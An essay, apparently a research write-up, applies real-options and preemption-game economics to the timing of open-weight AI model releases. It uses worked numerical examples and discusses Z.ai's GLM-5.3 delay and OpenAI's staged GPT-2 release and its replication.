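# The value of waiting to release model weights when rivals may release first

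## Why waiting can be worth something, and what a rival changes

A trained AI model is mostly a very large set of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts until the model produces useful answers. A developer can keep the weights on its own computers and let people use the model through a website or a programming interface, or it can publish the weights so that anyone can download, run and modify the model. Models with published weights are called open-weight models. Many people call them "open source", but most developers who publish weights don't publish the training data or training code (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, 2026).

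Publishing a model's weights lets researchers study the model from the inside, lets organisations run it on data that must not leave their premises, and lets small companies build on work they could never have paid for. Waiting delays these benefits, even when nobody else is about to publish.

### Why release is irreversible, and what staged release buys

The developer of a hosted model can update its safety filters, watch for abuse, block a customer or shut the whole system down. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, describes access to models as a spectrum on which the developer loses all these powers once it publishes the weights. People copy the files, retrain them and pass them on where the developer can't see. The developer can still publish a corrected version, but it reaches only those who choose to install it. The *International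 AI Safety Report 2026* states that nobody can recall released weights. The safeguards that a developer trains into a model also hold up poorly after release, since a small number of harmful training examples can undo them. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) adds that the resulting risks cross borders.

Releasing weights is irreversible, but not everyone can use the model immediately. Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025) estimated in *Beyond Release* that running Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model on one's own machines required at least $200,000 worth of processors, before the cost of servers. Such costs slow the spread of a model's effects, but the developer still cannot recall the files.

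Staged release is a middle option between keeping a model private and publishing it. The developer first offers smaller versions, hosted access or access for selected users, and publishes the full weights later. OpenAI did this with its language model GPT-2 in 2019. In August 2026 the Chinese developer Z.ai said it would hold back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks because the model was so capable at finding and exploiting security flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Selected security partners got access in the meantime. Z.ai released the weights after those partners had finished two weeks of evaluation, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Tse and colleagues cite the episode as an example of staged release in practice, though Z.ai co-wrote their framework and is not a neutral judge of the episode. *Beyond the Binary*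 (2026) proposes making the practice a general rule, with the degree of openness depending on the safety a developer has demonstrated.

Developers stage their releases both to give others time to prepare and to test their models. *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, by the American company Thinking Machines, presents staged releases as a way to get the surrounding world ready, including defenders. In July 2026 the company also previewed a small model, Inkling-Small, and said it would release the weights after testing, according to Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026). Testing matters for the option value of waiting because the results can change the developer's mind.

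How much a developer learns by waiting depends on what it does with the time. Hosted access shows how people use a model under the developer's supervision, but it shows little about what a hostile group could do with the weights after retraining them. To learn that, the developer has to attack its own model. Tse and colleagues recommend this because ordinary tests, which grade the model's answers to questions, give only a lower bound on the worst it can do. OpenAI tested its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b for resistance to tampering before publishing it in August 2025. By Zhang's account, the model scored within 1.2 percentage points of the company's best closed model on a test of practical biological knowledge, and the researchers concluded that release could add new biological risk. OpenAI still published the weights. A developer can learn something alarming and still judge that release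 is worth it, because such a finding is one consideration among several.

### The option value of waiting

A developer that keeps a model's weights closed can still release them later, but it cannot undo a release. Economists have studied choices between reversible and irreversible options since the 1970s, starting with decisions about land.

Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered the development of wild land that nobody can restore afterwards. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, later gave the argument in its barest form. An owner decides in each of two periods whether to develop a tract. Development in the first period settles the second period as well. At the start of the second period the owner learns what development and preservation are really worth. Let B(1) be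 the second-period benefit of a developed tract and B(0) that of a preserved one, both unknown at first. An owner who has waited, and who then learns, can expect

E[max{B(0), B(1)}],

the average of whichever choice turns out better. An owner who has waited but learns nothing can only pick the choice with the better average:

max{E[B(0)], E[B(1)]}.

The first quantity is never smaller than the second, because an owner who learns something is free to ignore it. Arrow and Fisher called the difference quasi-option value. The OECD defines it as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. Even an owner who doesn't mind risk and cares only about average outcomes gains from it.

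Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, reached the same conclusion in the same year from the case of a planned ring road around Paris that threatened public forests. Henry proved that a planner who replaces uncertain quantities with their averages will make irreversible decisions more often than is optimal. Fisher admits making this mistake, along with generations of other cost-benefit analysts.

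Business investment has the same structure. McDonald and Siegel (1986), in *The Value of Waiting to Invest*, let the value of a project wander randomly over time and asked when a firm should pay the fixed cost of starting it. The textbook answer is to invest as soon as the value exceeds the cost. But a firm that waits keeps the chance to profit if the value rises, and if the value falls it can simply decline. In their working paper, McDonald and Siegel (1982) derive the rule that the firm should invest only when value divided by cost reaches ε/(ε − 1), where ε is the positive solution of

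½σ²ε(ε − 1) + αε = ρ.

Here σ² is the variance of the project's growth rate, α its average growth and ρ the discount rate. If average growth is zero and the variance equals the discount rate, ε is 2, and the firm should wait until the project is worth twice what it costs. McDonald and Siegel thought such values quite ordinary for industrial projects. Nobody has a comparable estimate of σ² for AI models, so the factor of two should not be applied to them. The direction of the result still applies. The release threshold, which is how good prospects must look before release beats waiting, rises with how much a developer's assessment could still change.

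*Investment under Uncertainty* (1994), by Dixit and Pindyck, was the first book to treat the theory in detail. The theory is now called real options, because the chance to invest later resembles an option to buy a share at a fixed price. Fisher showed how their version and the environmental one fit together. Waiting has value only because the decision-maker learns something in the meantime and is still free to act on it.

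A delay has option value only if the developer can still decide not to release the weights. If Z.ai had been bound to publish GLM-5.3 on the fourteenth day whatever its partners found, the two weeks would still have been useful for repairs, but they would have had no option value.

Buhai (2025), in *Real Option AI*, has since applied this mathematics to the product releases of AI companies. In the model, a firm can make a cheap, reversible change (a "patch") or an expensive, less reversible one (a "pivot"). It waits until its private assessment reaches one of two thresholds. This produces long quiet periods broken by sudden releases, which resembles how AI companies behave. Buhai makes predictions about company disclosures but does not test them on data. The model includes one firm and its customers, but no competitor.

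### A model that may be harmful

A small example shows what the option is worth. A developer has a finished model. With probability 0.9 the model is benign, and publishing its weights is worth +20. With probability 0.1 it is harmful, and publishing is worth −100. The units are arbitrary. If the developer publishes now, it can expect

0.9 × 20 − 0.1 × 100 = 8.

This is positive, so someone who compares only averages would publish. Suppose instead that the developer waits one period, learns the truth, and publishes only if the model is benign. Benefits that arrive a period late count for nine tenths as much, so waiting yields

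0.9 × (0.9 × 20 + 0.1 × 0) = 16.2.

By waiting, the developer avoids an expected harm of 10 but loses 1.8 because the benefits of a benign model come late. The option to wait is worth the difference, 8.2.

A second way to split the same figure becomes useful once a rival enters. A developer that waited without learning anything would publish one period later on the same averages and get 0.9 × 8 = 7.2. Learning raises this to 16.2, so the information is worth 9. Delay alone lowers the value by 0.8, from 8 to 7.2. Traeger (2014), in *On option values in environmental and resource economics*, distinguishes the quasi-option value of Arrow and Fisher, which is the value of learning (here 9), from the option value of Dixit and Pindyck, which is the net value of waiting (here 8.2). Fisher had treated the two as formally equivalent. They differ in this example because a developer that expected to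 learn nothing would not wait.

The option to wait and learn also means the developer must be more confident that the model is benign before publishing immediately. The probability must exceed 98%, compared with 83% when the decision is based on average outcomes alone.

It is generous to assume perfect knowledge after one period. Zhang quotes the machine-learning professor David Krueger, who told Canadian legislators in February 2026 that existing tests can show a system to be dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe". To include such tests in the example, suppose they catch a harmful model with probability q and never raise a false alarm. Waiting then yields 7.2 + 9q, which beats 8 as soon as q exceeds about 0.09. Even a poor test justifies waiting here, because the harm is five times the benefit and the delay loses little value.

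### When someone else may publish first

So far the developer has controlled whether the model's capabilities become public. Now suppose that, with probability h, a rival publishes comparable weights during the waiting period, meaning those of another open model good enough to substitute for the one withheld. The rival does no checking. For simplicity, we assume that its model is harmful exactly when the developer's is, and that a second release has no further effect on the world.

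The probability h can cover more than a competitor's launch. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026), a formal model of release decisions, lists theft, leaks, independent development and distillation (training a new model on an existing one's outputs) among the ways a substitute can arrive.

Take first a developer that cares only about the total effect on the world and is indifferent to who causes it. If the rival publishes during the wait, the world gets the unchecked gamble after all, one period late, and that is worth 7.2. Waiting is therefore worth

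(1 − h) × 16.2 + h × 7.2 = 16.2 − 9h.

This stays above 8 until h reaches about 0.91, so this developer should wait even when a rival has an 80% chance of publishing first.

Now take a developer that wants to be first. It may be after users, revenue or reputation, and coming second is worth only 2 to it, already discounted. For this developer, waiting is worth

(1 − h) × 16.2 + h × 2 = 16.2 − 14.2h,

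which falls below 8 once h passes about 0.58.

| | Developer values the total effect on the world | Developer values being first |
|---|---|---|
| Publish now | 8 | 8 |
| Wait, and no rival publishes | 16.2 | 16.2 |
| Wait, and a rival publishes first | 7.2 | 2 |
| Waiting is better while h is below | 0.91 | 0.58 |

The model, the tests and the rival are the same in both columns. For the first developer, the rival's release wipes out the 9 units that the information was worth. The developer ends up where it would have been had it waited and learned nothing, which is 0.8 units worse off than if it had published at once. That is the loss from the delay alone. The second developer ends up 6 units worse off than if it had published at once, so a rival can make waiting harmful for it rather than just useless.

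A tenth of all benefits is a lot to lose from a two-week pause, and the two developers differ more when the loss is smaller. If waiting lost no benefits, the developer that wants to be first would still give up waiting once h, the chance of a rival's release during the wait, reached about 0.63. The other would never do worse by waiting, however high h was. A shorter pause also helps the developer that wants to be first by leaving the rival less time. If comparable weights arrive at a constant rate, an h of 0.58 corresponds to a wait of about 0.86 times the average time until they appear, and an h of 0.91 to about 2.4 times. So if comparable weights were six months away on average, and waiting still lost a tenth of the benefits, the developer that wants to be first could wait about five months without doing worse than if it released immediately, and the other could wait more than fourteen.

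Weak tests narrow the range of h over which each developer should wait. When the tests catch only half of harmful models, the first developer should wait if h is below 0.82, and the second only if h is below 0.38.

In 1982, McDonald and Siegel modeled an "unprotected innovator" who holds back a new product and loses the project's entire value if someone else introduces a better or cheaper one first. They proved that this risk has the same effect on the decision as raising the discount rate from ρ to ρ + λ, where λ is the rival's arrival rate. In their example, with both ρ and σ² at 0.02 a year, the firm should wait until value is twice cost. A rival expected once in 25 years lowers the required ratio to 1.5, one expected every ten years lowers it to 1.33, and one expected every year lowers it to about 1.10. The ratio never falls below one, so the risk of a rival makes the firm willing to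 invest sooner, but never at an expected loss.

A real developer will usually have both motives. If it gives equal weight to the total effect and to its own place in the race, the break-even h is about 0.71. A developer's stated motives do not determine its break-even h, because a company can sincerely care about the world and still believe that the world is better off if it comes first instead of a less careful competitor. In the example, that belief lowers the value of coming second, so the developer will act much like one that wants the revenue.

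How a developer responds to news about its rivals also depends on which motive prevails. If waiting has merely become useless, news that a competitor is close to release gives the developer little reason to hurry, because publishing sooner would avoid only the small loss from delay. If waiting has become harmful to the developer, the same news is a reason to publish sooner. If the competitor reasons the same way, each developer's haste raises the h that the other faces. Economists study this feedback as preemption games, but the example leaves it out because it keeps h fixed.

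Five views of open-weight release replace the example's simple assumptions in different ways. The first is that competition forces early release, because developers who fear coming second will each move before the other until little of the value of waiting is left. The second is that one developer's delay changes nothing, because outside groups will reproduce a withheld model anyway, so only the risk that a release adds to what is already available should count. Supporters of delay reply that it still gains time, because substitutes do not reach everyone at once, and withholding weights may slow some dangerous users more than it slows defenders. The fourth view is that moving second can be better than moving first, because the developer that waited can learn from its rival's release. The fifth is that developers should wait together, because commitments among them, shared standards or legally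 required delays lower the chance that anyone publishes before the checking is done.

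## The case that competition forces early release: preemption games

Economists have studied races to move first since the 1980s, mostly races to build factories, open shops or adopt new production methods. In their models, how much competition reduces the option value of waiting depends on how the rival behaves. In the simplest case, the rival makes no decisions and just enters at some point.

### A rival that arrives at random

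McDonald and Siegel account for a rival that arrives at random, at a constant rate λ, by adding λ to the discount rate ρ. A firm that plans to invest t years from now collects only if no rival has arrived by then, which has probability e^(−λt). Money received in t years is worth e^(−ρt) times the same amount today. Multiplying the two gives e^(−(ρ+λ)t), the discount factor of a firm with no rival and a discount rate of ρ + λ.

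From here on, the examples use a discount rate of 5% a year, no average growth and a volatility σ of 0.3, meaning that the project's value V typically moves by about 30% in a year. These are round numbers for illustration. With I as the project's cost, the firm still invests when V/I reaches ε/(ε − 1), but ε is now the positive solution of

½σ²ε(ε − 1) = ρ + λ.

| Rival's arrival rate λ (per year) | Average time until the rival arrives | Invest when V/I reaches | Value of the option when V = I |
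|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | never | 2.5 | 0.33 × I |
| 0.5 | two years | 1.33 | 0.10 × I |
| 2 | six months | 1.16 | 0.05 × I |

The last column shows the value of holding the option on a project that would only break even if the firm launched it today. A rival expected in two years removes about two thirds of that value. Most of the loss comes from adding a rival at all. Making the rival four times as likely lowers the threshold only from 1.33 to 1.16.

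These figures assume that the option is worth nothing once the rival has moved, and that a firm that has already invested loses nothing when the rival moves. Both assumptions are strong when applied to model weights. A developer that finds comparable weights online can still publish its own, and some users will prefer the developer's version. If the rival's release only halved the option's value at that moment, the firm would add λ/2 to its discount rate instead of λ. At an arrival rate of 0.5, the threshold would then be 1.47.

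The formula doesn't fit a developer that cares only about the total effect on the world, because releasing sooner would avoid only the small loss from delay. It also treats λ as fixed, although real competitors respond to each other.

### Two firms that watch each other

In *Preemption and Rent Equalization in the Adoption of New Technology* (Fudenberg and Tirole, 1985), the rival chooses when to adopt. Two identical firms can each adopt a new technology once, and neither can reverse its adoption. Adoption gets cheaper every year, so both have a reason to wait. The argument uses three curves, which Steg (2018) redraws and explains in *Preemptive Investment under Uncertainty*. L(t) is the payoff of a firm that adopts first, at time t, when the other then responds as well as it can. F(t) is the other firm's payoff. M(t) is each firm's payoff if both adopt at t.

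At the start, F lies above L because adoption is still so expensive that each firm would rather let the other go first. Later, L rises above F because the leader will have the market to itself for a while. The curves meet again once adoption is so cheap that the second firm would follow immediately.

In one case that Steg plots, adoption costs 1 at the start and gets about 8% cheaper each year, and the discount rate is 2%. The technology earns 0.03 a year for a sole adopter and 0.012 for each firm if two adopt. With these numbers, a firm that no rival could preempt would adopt in year 15. The second adopter does best to wait until about year 26, when the cost has fallen far enough to make adoption worthwhile in a shared market.

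Suppose both firms expect the first adoption in year 15. Either can do better by adopting a month earlier and taking the leader's payoff. The other firm can work this out too, so it would adopt two months earlier. The undercutting continues back to a little after year 7, where L equals F, a date economists call the preemption point. Before then, a firm would rather come second, so it no longer gains by undercutting.

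One firm adopts then, and the other waits until year 26. Both get a payoff of 0.28 in present value, while a leader that could safely have waited until year 15 would have got 0.36. This is called rent equalisation, because the firms compete to be first until the cost of moving early cancels the advantage of leading.

Firms race to adopt first partly because adoption is irreversible. The second firm knows that the leader can't withdraw and that it would have to share the market, so it stays out for years, and the firms compete to be the one that has the market to itself during that time. Preemption also depends on firms being able to react to each other. Steg notes that it doesn't appear in an earlier model by Reinganum, in which firms commit to their adoption dates in advance and can't respond to each other. The theory doesn't always predict a race. Fudenberg and Tirole showed that two firms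 may both adopt late, at the same time, if the gain from preemption is small enough. They also showed that rents are equal with two firms but not generally with more.

### The same race under uncertainty

Costs in that example fall on a known schedule, so a firm that waits saves money but learns nothing. Smets combined the race with real options in 1991 for two firms in different countries, and Grenadier did the same for property developers in 1996. *Strategic Investment under Uncertainty* (Huisman, Kort and colleagues, 2004) reviews this work and sets out its simplest version, in which two firms can enter a new market.

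Demand, Y, wanders at random and both firms can see it. A firm alone in the market earns Y × D(1) a year. When two firms are in, each earns Y × D(2), where D(2) is smaller. Entry costs I. Once the leader has entered, the other firm has nobody left to fear and can follow the ordinary real-options rule. With no average growth, it enters when demand reaches

Y_F = [ε/(ε − 1)] × ρI/D(2).

Suppose I and D(1) are both 1, D(2) is 0.5, and the discount rate and volatility are still 5% and 0.3. Then ε is 5/3 and the factor in square brackets is 2.5. A firm with no rival would enter at Y = 0.125, which is 2.5 times the break-even level of 0.05, at which permanent income just covers the cost. The second of two firms would enter at Y = 0.25.

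To find when the first one enters, compare the two payoffs at a demand level Y below 0.25:

L(Y) = 20Y − 1 − 2.5 × (4Y)^(5/3)

F(Y) = 1.5 × (4Y)^(5/3)

In the first line, 20Y is the value of earning Y forever at a 5% discount rate, and 1 is the cost of entry. The last term is the income the leader will lose when the follower enters. That loss is worth 2.5 at the time of entry, and the factor (4Y)^(5/3) scales it down because the follower's entry is distant and may never happen. The follower's payoff is the 1.5 it will gain if demand ever reaches 0.25, scaled down by the same factor.

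The two payoffs are equal at a demand of about 0.080, so the first firm enters there, well below the 0.125 at which it would have entered alone. Each firm is then worth 0.22. A firm guaranteed the right to go first would also have waited until 0.125, and would have been worth 0.34 at a demand of 0.080. The threat of preemption therefore reduces the leader's value by about a third.

Racing also loses the information a firm would gain by waiting. The hurried leader enters when demand is 0.080, while a patient firm would wait for 0.125. With no average growth, the chance that demand ever climbs from 0.080 to 0.125 is 0.080/0.125, or 64%. In the other 36% of cases, the leader enters a market that a patient firm never would have. For a developer deciding whether to publish weights, those cases correspond to models that more waiting would have shown to be not worth releasing.

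Even so, the leader doesn't rush in at the break-even level. Allowing for the competition to come, its project at 0.080 is worth about 1.22 times what it costs. The race stops where coming second becomes equally attractive, and here coming second is worth something because the follower keeps its own option to wait. If the market is less valuable when shared, the first firm moves sooner:

| Income factor when two firms share the market, D(2) | First firm enters at | Second firm enters at |
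|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.099 | 0.167 |
| 0.5 | 0.080 | 0.25 |
| 0.25 | 0.065 | 0.50 |
| 0 (winner takes all) | 0.050 | never |

Competition eliminates the value of waiting completely only in the last row. The view that rivals force early release therefore partly assumes that the second open-weight model to be released is worth little to its developer. That value could differ a lot between developers. A company that wants its model to become the standard on which others build has much to lose by coming second, while a chipmaker that publishes weights to sell chips may lose very little.

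There is also a risk that both firms jump at once. If demand rises gradually, one firm enters at the preemption point and the other holds back. But if the market opens when demand is already above that point, each firm wants to be the leader and neither has a reason to give way. Smets, and Dixit and Pindyck after him, assumed that something like a coin toss settles the matter. Huisman and colleagues argue that identical firms have no such device and will each enter with a probability of

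(L − F)/(L − M),

repeating the choice until someone has moved. In their numerical example leading is worth 39.05, following 27.95 and joint entry 14.29. Each firm becomes the sole leader with a probability of about 36%, and in a little under 30% of cases both enter together and get the worst of the three payoffs. On average each firm ends up with the follower's payoff, so rents are equal here as well. Something similar could happen in AI if a new training method suddenly gave several developers comparable models in the same month. None of them would have had the chance to move quietly at the preemption point.

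These results do not depend on the particular random process. Thijssen (2006), in *Non-Exclusive Real Options and the Principle of Rent-Equalisation*, proved that rents are equal for a much wider class of processes, as long as there is an advantage in moving first. Steg later proved that firms do best by waiting before the preemption point, a step that several well-known papers had skipped.

### A rival that lags behind

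Firms have the least room to wait when they are identical. Huisman and colleagues report that rent equalisation, where the first and second entrants earn the same payoff, disappears once one firm has a higher cost of entry than the other. The lower-cost firm then only has to enter just before its rival would want to, rather than as early as the point where it would itself be indifferent between leading and following.

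If one firm's entry cost in the duopoly above stays at 1 and the other's rises to 1.2, the higher-cost firm would want to lead only once demand reaches about 0.105. The lower-cost firm can therefore wait until then instead of entering at 0.080. If its rival's cost is 1.3, it can wait until 0.121. If its rival's cost is about a third higher than its own, it can wait until 0.125, when it would enter if it had no rival. So even a rival that is certain to follow if demand grows can have no effect on when the leader enters.

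These figures don't convert into months, because a lag in development time isn't the same as a higher cost, but they show how quickly the pressure to preempt fades as rivals become less alike. Preemption should be strongest among developers with nearly equal models and similar reasons for publishing them. A developer with a clear lead over other open models gives up more than it needs to if it acts as though a rival were close behind.

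A developer may not know that it has a lead, because it can test its rivals' published models but has to guess what they still have in training.

### Rivals whose costs are hidden

Lambrecht and Perraudin (1999) built this uncertainty into the model in *Real Options and Preemption under Incomplete Information*. Each firm knows its own cost of investing but only the range from which its rival's cost was randomly drawn. The first to invest gets the whole market. They give the example of Wal-Mart, which in the 1960s and 1970s opened discount stores in towns too small to support two.

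A firm in this position invests when the income on offer, x, reaches

x* = [(ε + g)/(ε + g − 1)] × ρk,

again with no average growth. The new quantity g describes the danger from the rival. If income rises by 1% to a new high, g is roughly the percentage chance that the rival invests during that rise. When g is zero the formula becomes the rule for a firm alone. With the figures used above, a lone firm waits for 2.5 times the break-even income. A g of 1 lowers this to 1.6 times, and a g of 5, the value Lambrecht and Perraudin use in their own illustrations, lowers it to about 1.18. Several similar rivals add up, so that five with a g of 1 each are as threatening as one with a g of 5.

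Firms keep some of the value of waiting when they are uncertain about their rivals. In this model, the second firm to release gets nothing, so two firms that knew they were identical would keep moving their releases earlier until they only broke even. A firm that has to guess weighs the chance of losing the race against the gain from waiting a little longer, and it releases somewhere between the break-even point and the date it would choose without a rival. A developer that published accurate news of its progress might therefore push firms in a close race to release even earlier.

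A firm also learns about its rival's costs when the rival doesn't invest. Each time income reaches a new high and the rival still hasn't invested, the firm concludes that those costs must be higher than it had feared, and its own position becomes more valuable. It learns nothing from the rival's inaction at other times, because nobody would have invested then. This part of the model applies poorly to AI, because a rival that has released nothing for six months has had that time to train its next model.

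### What people did in a laboratory

Anderson, Friedman and Oprea (2010) tested the hidden-cost version on people in *Preemption Games*, and their 2008 working paper gives the details. The 72 participants were students at the University of California, Santa Cruz. Each watched the value of an investment on a screen, where it started at 50 and moved up or down by 3% five times a second. The computer drew each student's cost at random between 50 and 80 and showed it only to that student. A student who pressed the space bar earned the current value minus the cost. The opportunity could also vanish at any moment, so waiting was risky even without competitors.

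The students first played ten rounds alone. They then played 25 rounds in groups of three, reshuffled each round, in which only the first to invest earned anything. This produced 600 three-way races. For half the students, the conditions were set so that a lone investor should wait for a value 50% above cost. For the other half, that threshold was 80% above cost.

When playing alone, the two halves invested at median values of about 80 and 87. In groups of three, both medians dropped to 66 or 67. The lowest-cost player won about 80% of the races and the highest-cost player won fewer than 5%, much as the theory predicts. When a player with a higher cost won, the costs were usually close.

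The two sets of conditions differed in how much players could gain by waiting. Students playing alone responded to this difference, but in the races it had no detectable effect on when players moved, because they were paying attention to each other. If developers behave the same way, finding that more testing would be especially valuable for a model may do little to delay its release.

The students also invested sooner with practice. They started by holding out for about seven or eight points above cost, and this margin shrank by between a tenth and a fifth of a point each round. Anderson and colleagues had expected behaviour to be stable over time. Students playing alone also invested earlier than they should have, so part of the hurry in the races may be ordinary impatience. The experiment shows a smaller effect of competition than the theory predicts.

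The experiment is good evidence that people understand preemption without being taught it, but weaker evidence about how companies behave, since they take months over such decisions and employ people to argue for delay. The students also played for a winner-take-all prize, and the theory predicts the least waiting under that condition.

### From market entry to model release

To apply these models to open weights, we can treat the entry cost as the income the developer could have earned by selling access to a closed model, plus whatever share of any later harm it expects to bear itself. Uploading the files adds almost nothing. All the thresholds in the duopoly are proportional to this entry cost. A developer that will bear hardly any of the harm therefore has a low threshold even without a rival, and competition only brings forward a release that would have come too early anyway.

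Qi (2026), in *Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems*, builds a preemption game for AI directly. Two firms start developing a model at the same time, and each chooses when to release. A model's quality after t units of development is

q(t) = 1 − e^(−γt),

where γ is the speed of improvement, so quality rises quickly at first and then levels off below 1. The first to release gets a share s of the market, and the second gets 1 − s. If they release together, each gets half. A firm's payoff is quality times market share, discounted at a rate r.

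A firm alone waits until further improvement no longer makes up for the delay, which happens at

t = (1/γ) × ln[(γ + r)/r].

With γ = 1 and r = 0.1 that is 2.40, and the model has then reached 91% of its maximum quality. With two firms, the leader's release moves back to the date at which leading and following pay equally:

e^(−rt) × q(t) × s = e^(−2.40r) × q(2.40) × (1 − s).

The left side is the payoff from releasing first at t. The right side is the payoff from letting the other firm go first and releasing the better model at 2.40. Solving for t gives:

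| First mover's market share, s | Leader releases at | Quality at release |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (no advantage) | 2.40 | 0.91 |
| 0.6 | 0.72 | 0.51 |
| 0.7 | 0.38 | 0.32 |
| 0.8 | 0.20 | 0.18 |

Even a modest advantage, such as the leader getting 60% of the market instead of half, leads it to give up 70% of its development time. Qi also calculates that the best release time for society, counting the harm done by poor models, is 2.64 in the baseline case. A firm without a rival would release only slightly before then, so competition accounts for almost all of the haste.

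Qi wrongly concludes that both firms release at the early date. If one firm releases at 0.72 with s = 0.6, the other gets a payoff of about 0.24 by releasing at the same moment and 0.29 by waiting until 2.40, so it will wait. Qi assumes this in the equation for the leader's date and in the version of the model where one firm develops faster than the other. The consistent result is the one Fudenberg and Tirole found, in which a single early release is followed much later by a better one. Qi's prediction that releases should cluster in time therefore doesn't follow from the model, and the case for hurried release holds for only one of the two developers.

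The size of the effect depends on the assumption that the first firm to release keeps the larger share of users permanently, even if its rival releases a moment later. With s = 0.6, the leader keeps 60% of users even though its model stays at 51% of maximum quality and the follower's arrives at 91%. In practice, developers replace their models, and users of open weights can switch by downloading a different file. If the first mover's share lasted only until a better model appeared, releasing first would be worth much less and the leader would wait longer.

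Another reason the basic model fits open weights poorly is that its payoff is market revenue, which a published model doesn't earn directly. Qi treats open release separately, as a move by a firm that has fallen behind. Giving its model away makes it easier for users to switch, which reduces the first mover's advantage, and the firm hopes to profit from its other businesses. Qi suggests that this is why Meta published its Llama models. Qi also argues that the leading firm, anticipating this move, will release even sooner. In the basic model, however, a smaller first-mover advantage leads to later release. Which effect is stronger depends on whether the leader can collect its reward before the free model arrives, and Qi doesn't calculate this.

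### Where the analogy with open weights breaks down

Qi assumes that better models do less harm, and that a perfect one does none. This makes sense for a chatbot that gives wrong medical advice, but it is doubtful for dual-use models, whose skills serve attackers as well as defenders. The danger that led Z.ai to hold back GLM-5.3, for instance, came from the model's quality. If harm grows with capability, a race that brings out weaker models sooner could reduce the harm done by each release. The main worry about haste is that developers will skip safety testing on a model that is already capable. Representing that risk would require separate measures of capability and safety, which Qi combines into "quality".

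The firm in this game also learns nothing by waiting. Quality rises along a known curve, so the firm knows at the start exactly how good its model will be on any later date. It loses development time to competition, but not information. In the duopoly of Huisman and colleagues, firms do learn over time, but about demand, which both can observe whether or not they have entered. A developer learns whether its model is dangerous by testing it, at a pace that depends partly on its own effort, and may keep the results to itself. None of these preemption games describes that kind of learning.

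Qi sketches two extensions that come closer. In one, quality fluctuates at random, so continued development has option value, but Qi doesn't work out how two firms would then race. In the other, a firm releases its model in stages. It first releases the model to a fraction of the market, observes a signal about how harmful it is, and then decides whether to release it more widely. The first stage is more valuable when the harm is more uncertain. Qi argues that a larger first-mover advantage will make the limited stages fewer and shorter, because a firm that serves only part of the market forgoes some of that advantage in the meantime.

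This argument is plausible, and it is the most direct statement of the view that competition erodes the option value of waiting. But it includes only what the developer gives up during the limited stage and leaves out how its rival responds. During a two-week stage, the developer risks only what a competitor could take in two weeks. If no competitor is that close, the developer can finish its tests and lose very little.

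## The case that one developer's delay changes nothing: replication and marginal risk

A developer that doesn't care about being first can still decide that waiting is pointless. If others are going to publish the same capability anyway, holding a model back prevents no harm and only delays the benefits. In the earlier example of a possibly harmful model, a developer that valued only the total effect on the world should have published immediately if the chance of a rival's release during the wait exceeded 91%. The argument therefore requires that a copy be almost certain to appear before the developer has learned whether the model is harmful, not just likely to appear eventually.

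OpenAI's GPT-2 is a good case to start from, because outsiders copied it while the company was still releasing it in stages.

### GPT-2 and its copies

OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019. It had trained four versions, the largest with about 1.5 billion parameters (the individual numbers that make up the weights), but published only the smallest, with 124 million. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) explains that the company feared people would use the larger versions to write fake news, impersonate others by email and automate abuse on social media. At first OpenAI withheld them. It adopted a staged release only in May, according to MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019). It published the 355-million version that month, the 774-million version in August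 and the full model in November.

Meanwhile, four research organisations studied the unpublished model under agreements with OpenAI. In August the company said that their findings, or malicious use of the 774-million-parameter version, could still change its plan to publish the full model, so the delay had option value.

By then OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, but nobody had published a full-size model. Hugging Face, a company that makes language software, had held back a large model of its own. A team from the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington had also held back Grover, a similar system it had built. Connor Leahy, a student at the Technical University of Munich, had announced that he would publish his copy, but changed his mind after talking to other researchers.

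This kind of restraint fails if even one group publishes. If six groups each have an independent one-in-five chance of publishing, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.8⁶, or 74%. OpenAI couldn't make even a rough estimate like this because most groups wouldn't tell it how far along their replications were.

Later in August, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two master's students at Brown University with no previous experience of language modelling, published their copy. *OpenGPT-2* puts the cost of training at about $50,000 of cloud computing, which Google provided. The team rebuilt the training data by collecting web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted, and their model predicted text about as well as the original on most of the datasets they tried.

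They argued that OpenAI's delay could work only if models like GPT-2 were hard to copy, and that their own copy was evidence that such models weren't. They reasoned that keeping it private would protect nobody, since many others could make one too. They also thought publishing it would help defenders, because large language models were the best tools for detecting text written by such models. Cohen told MIT Technology Review that withholding GPT-2 slowed work on countermeasures more than it slowed replication.

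The students copied GPT-2 easily, partly because of what others had already published. They adapted the Grover team's code and used a text encoder that OpenAI had released with its smaller models. Solaiman and colleagues conceded that once OpenAI had described GPT-2 and released a small version, secrecy could no longer stop motivated people from replicating the rest. A staged release can therefore help others produce comparable weights sooner.

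The evidence on detection is less favourable to the students. When OpenAI used the full GPT-2 to recognise machine-written text, the model was right 83% to 85% of the time. A simple detector that counted words and word pairs was right at least 93% of the time on text produced with the same settings. OpenAI's best detector, at about 95%, was built from a different published model and outperformed detectors of the same size built from GPT-2. The Grover team had instead found that a generator was the best detector of its own text, so the question was still open. But anyone could train a detector without the weights, using samples from all four versions that OpenAI had published in May. The weights matter more for studying text from retrained versions, on which the accuracy of OpenAI's simple detector fell to 76%.

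### What OpenAI learned in nine months

OpenAI's staff watched websites and forums where people organise disinformation and abuse. They found people discussing how to misuse GPT-2, but no working tools and no clear cases of misuse. The discussion had died down by mid-May, and those involved seemed to know little about machine learning. Solaiman and colleagues concluded that unskilled abusers were a less immediate threat than the company had thought, though they said they could not see what governments or sophisticated criminals were doing.

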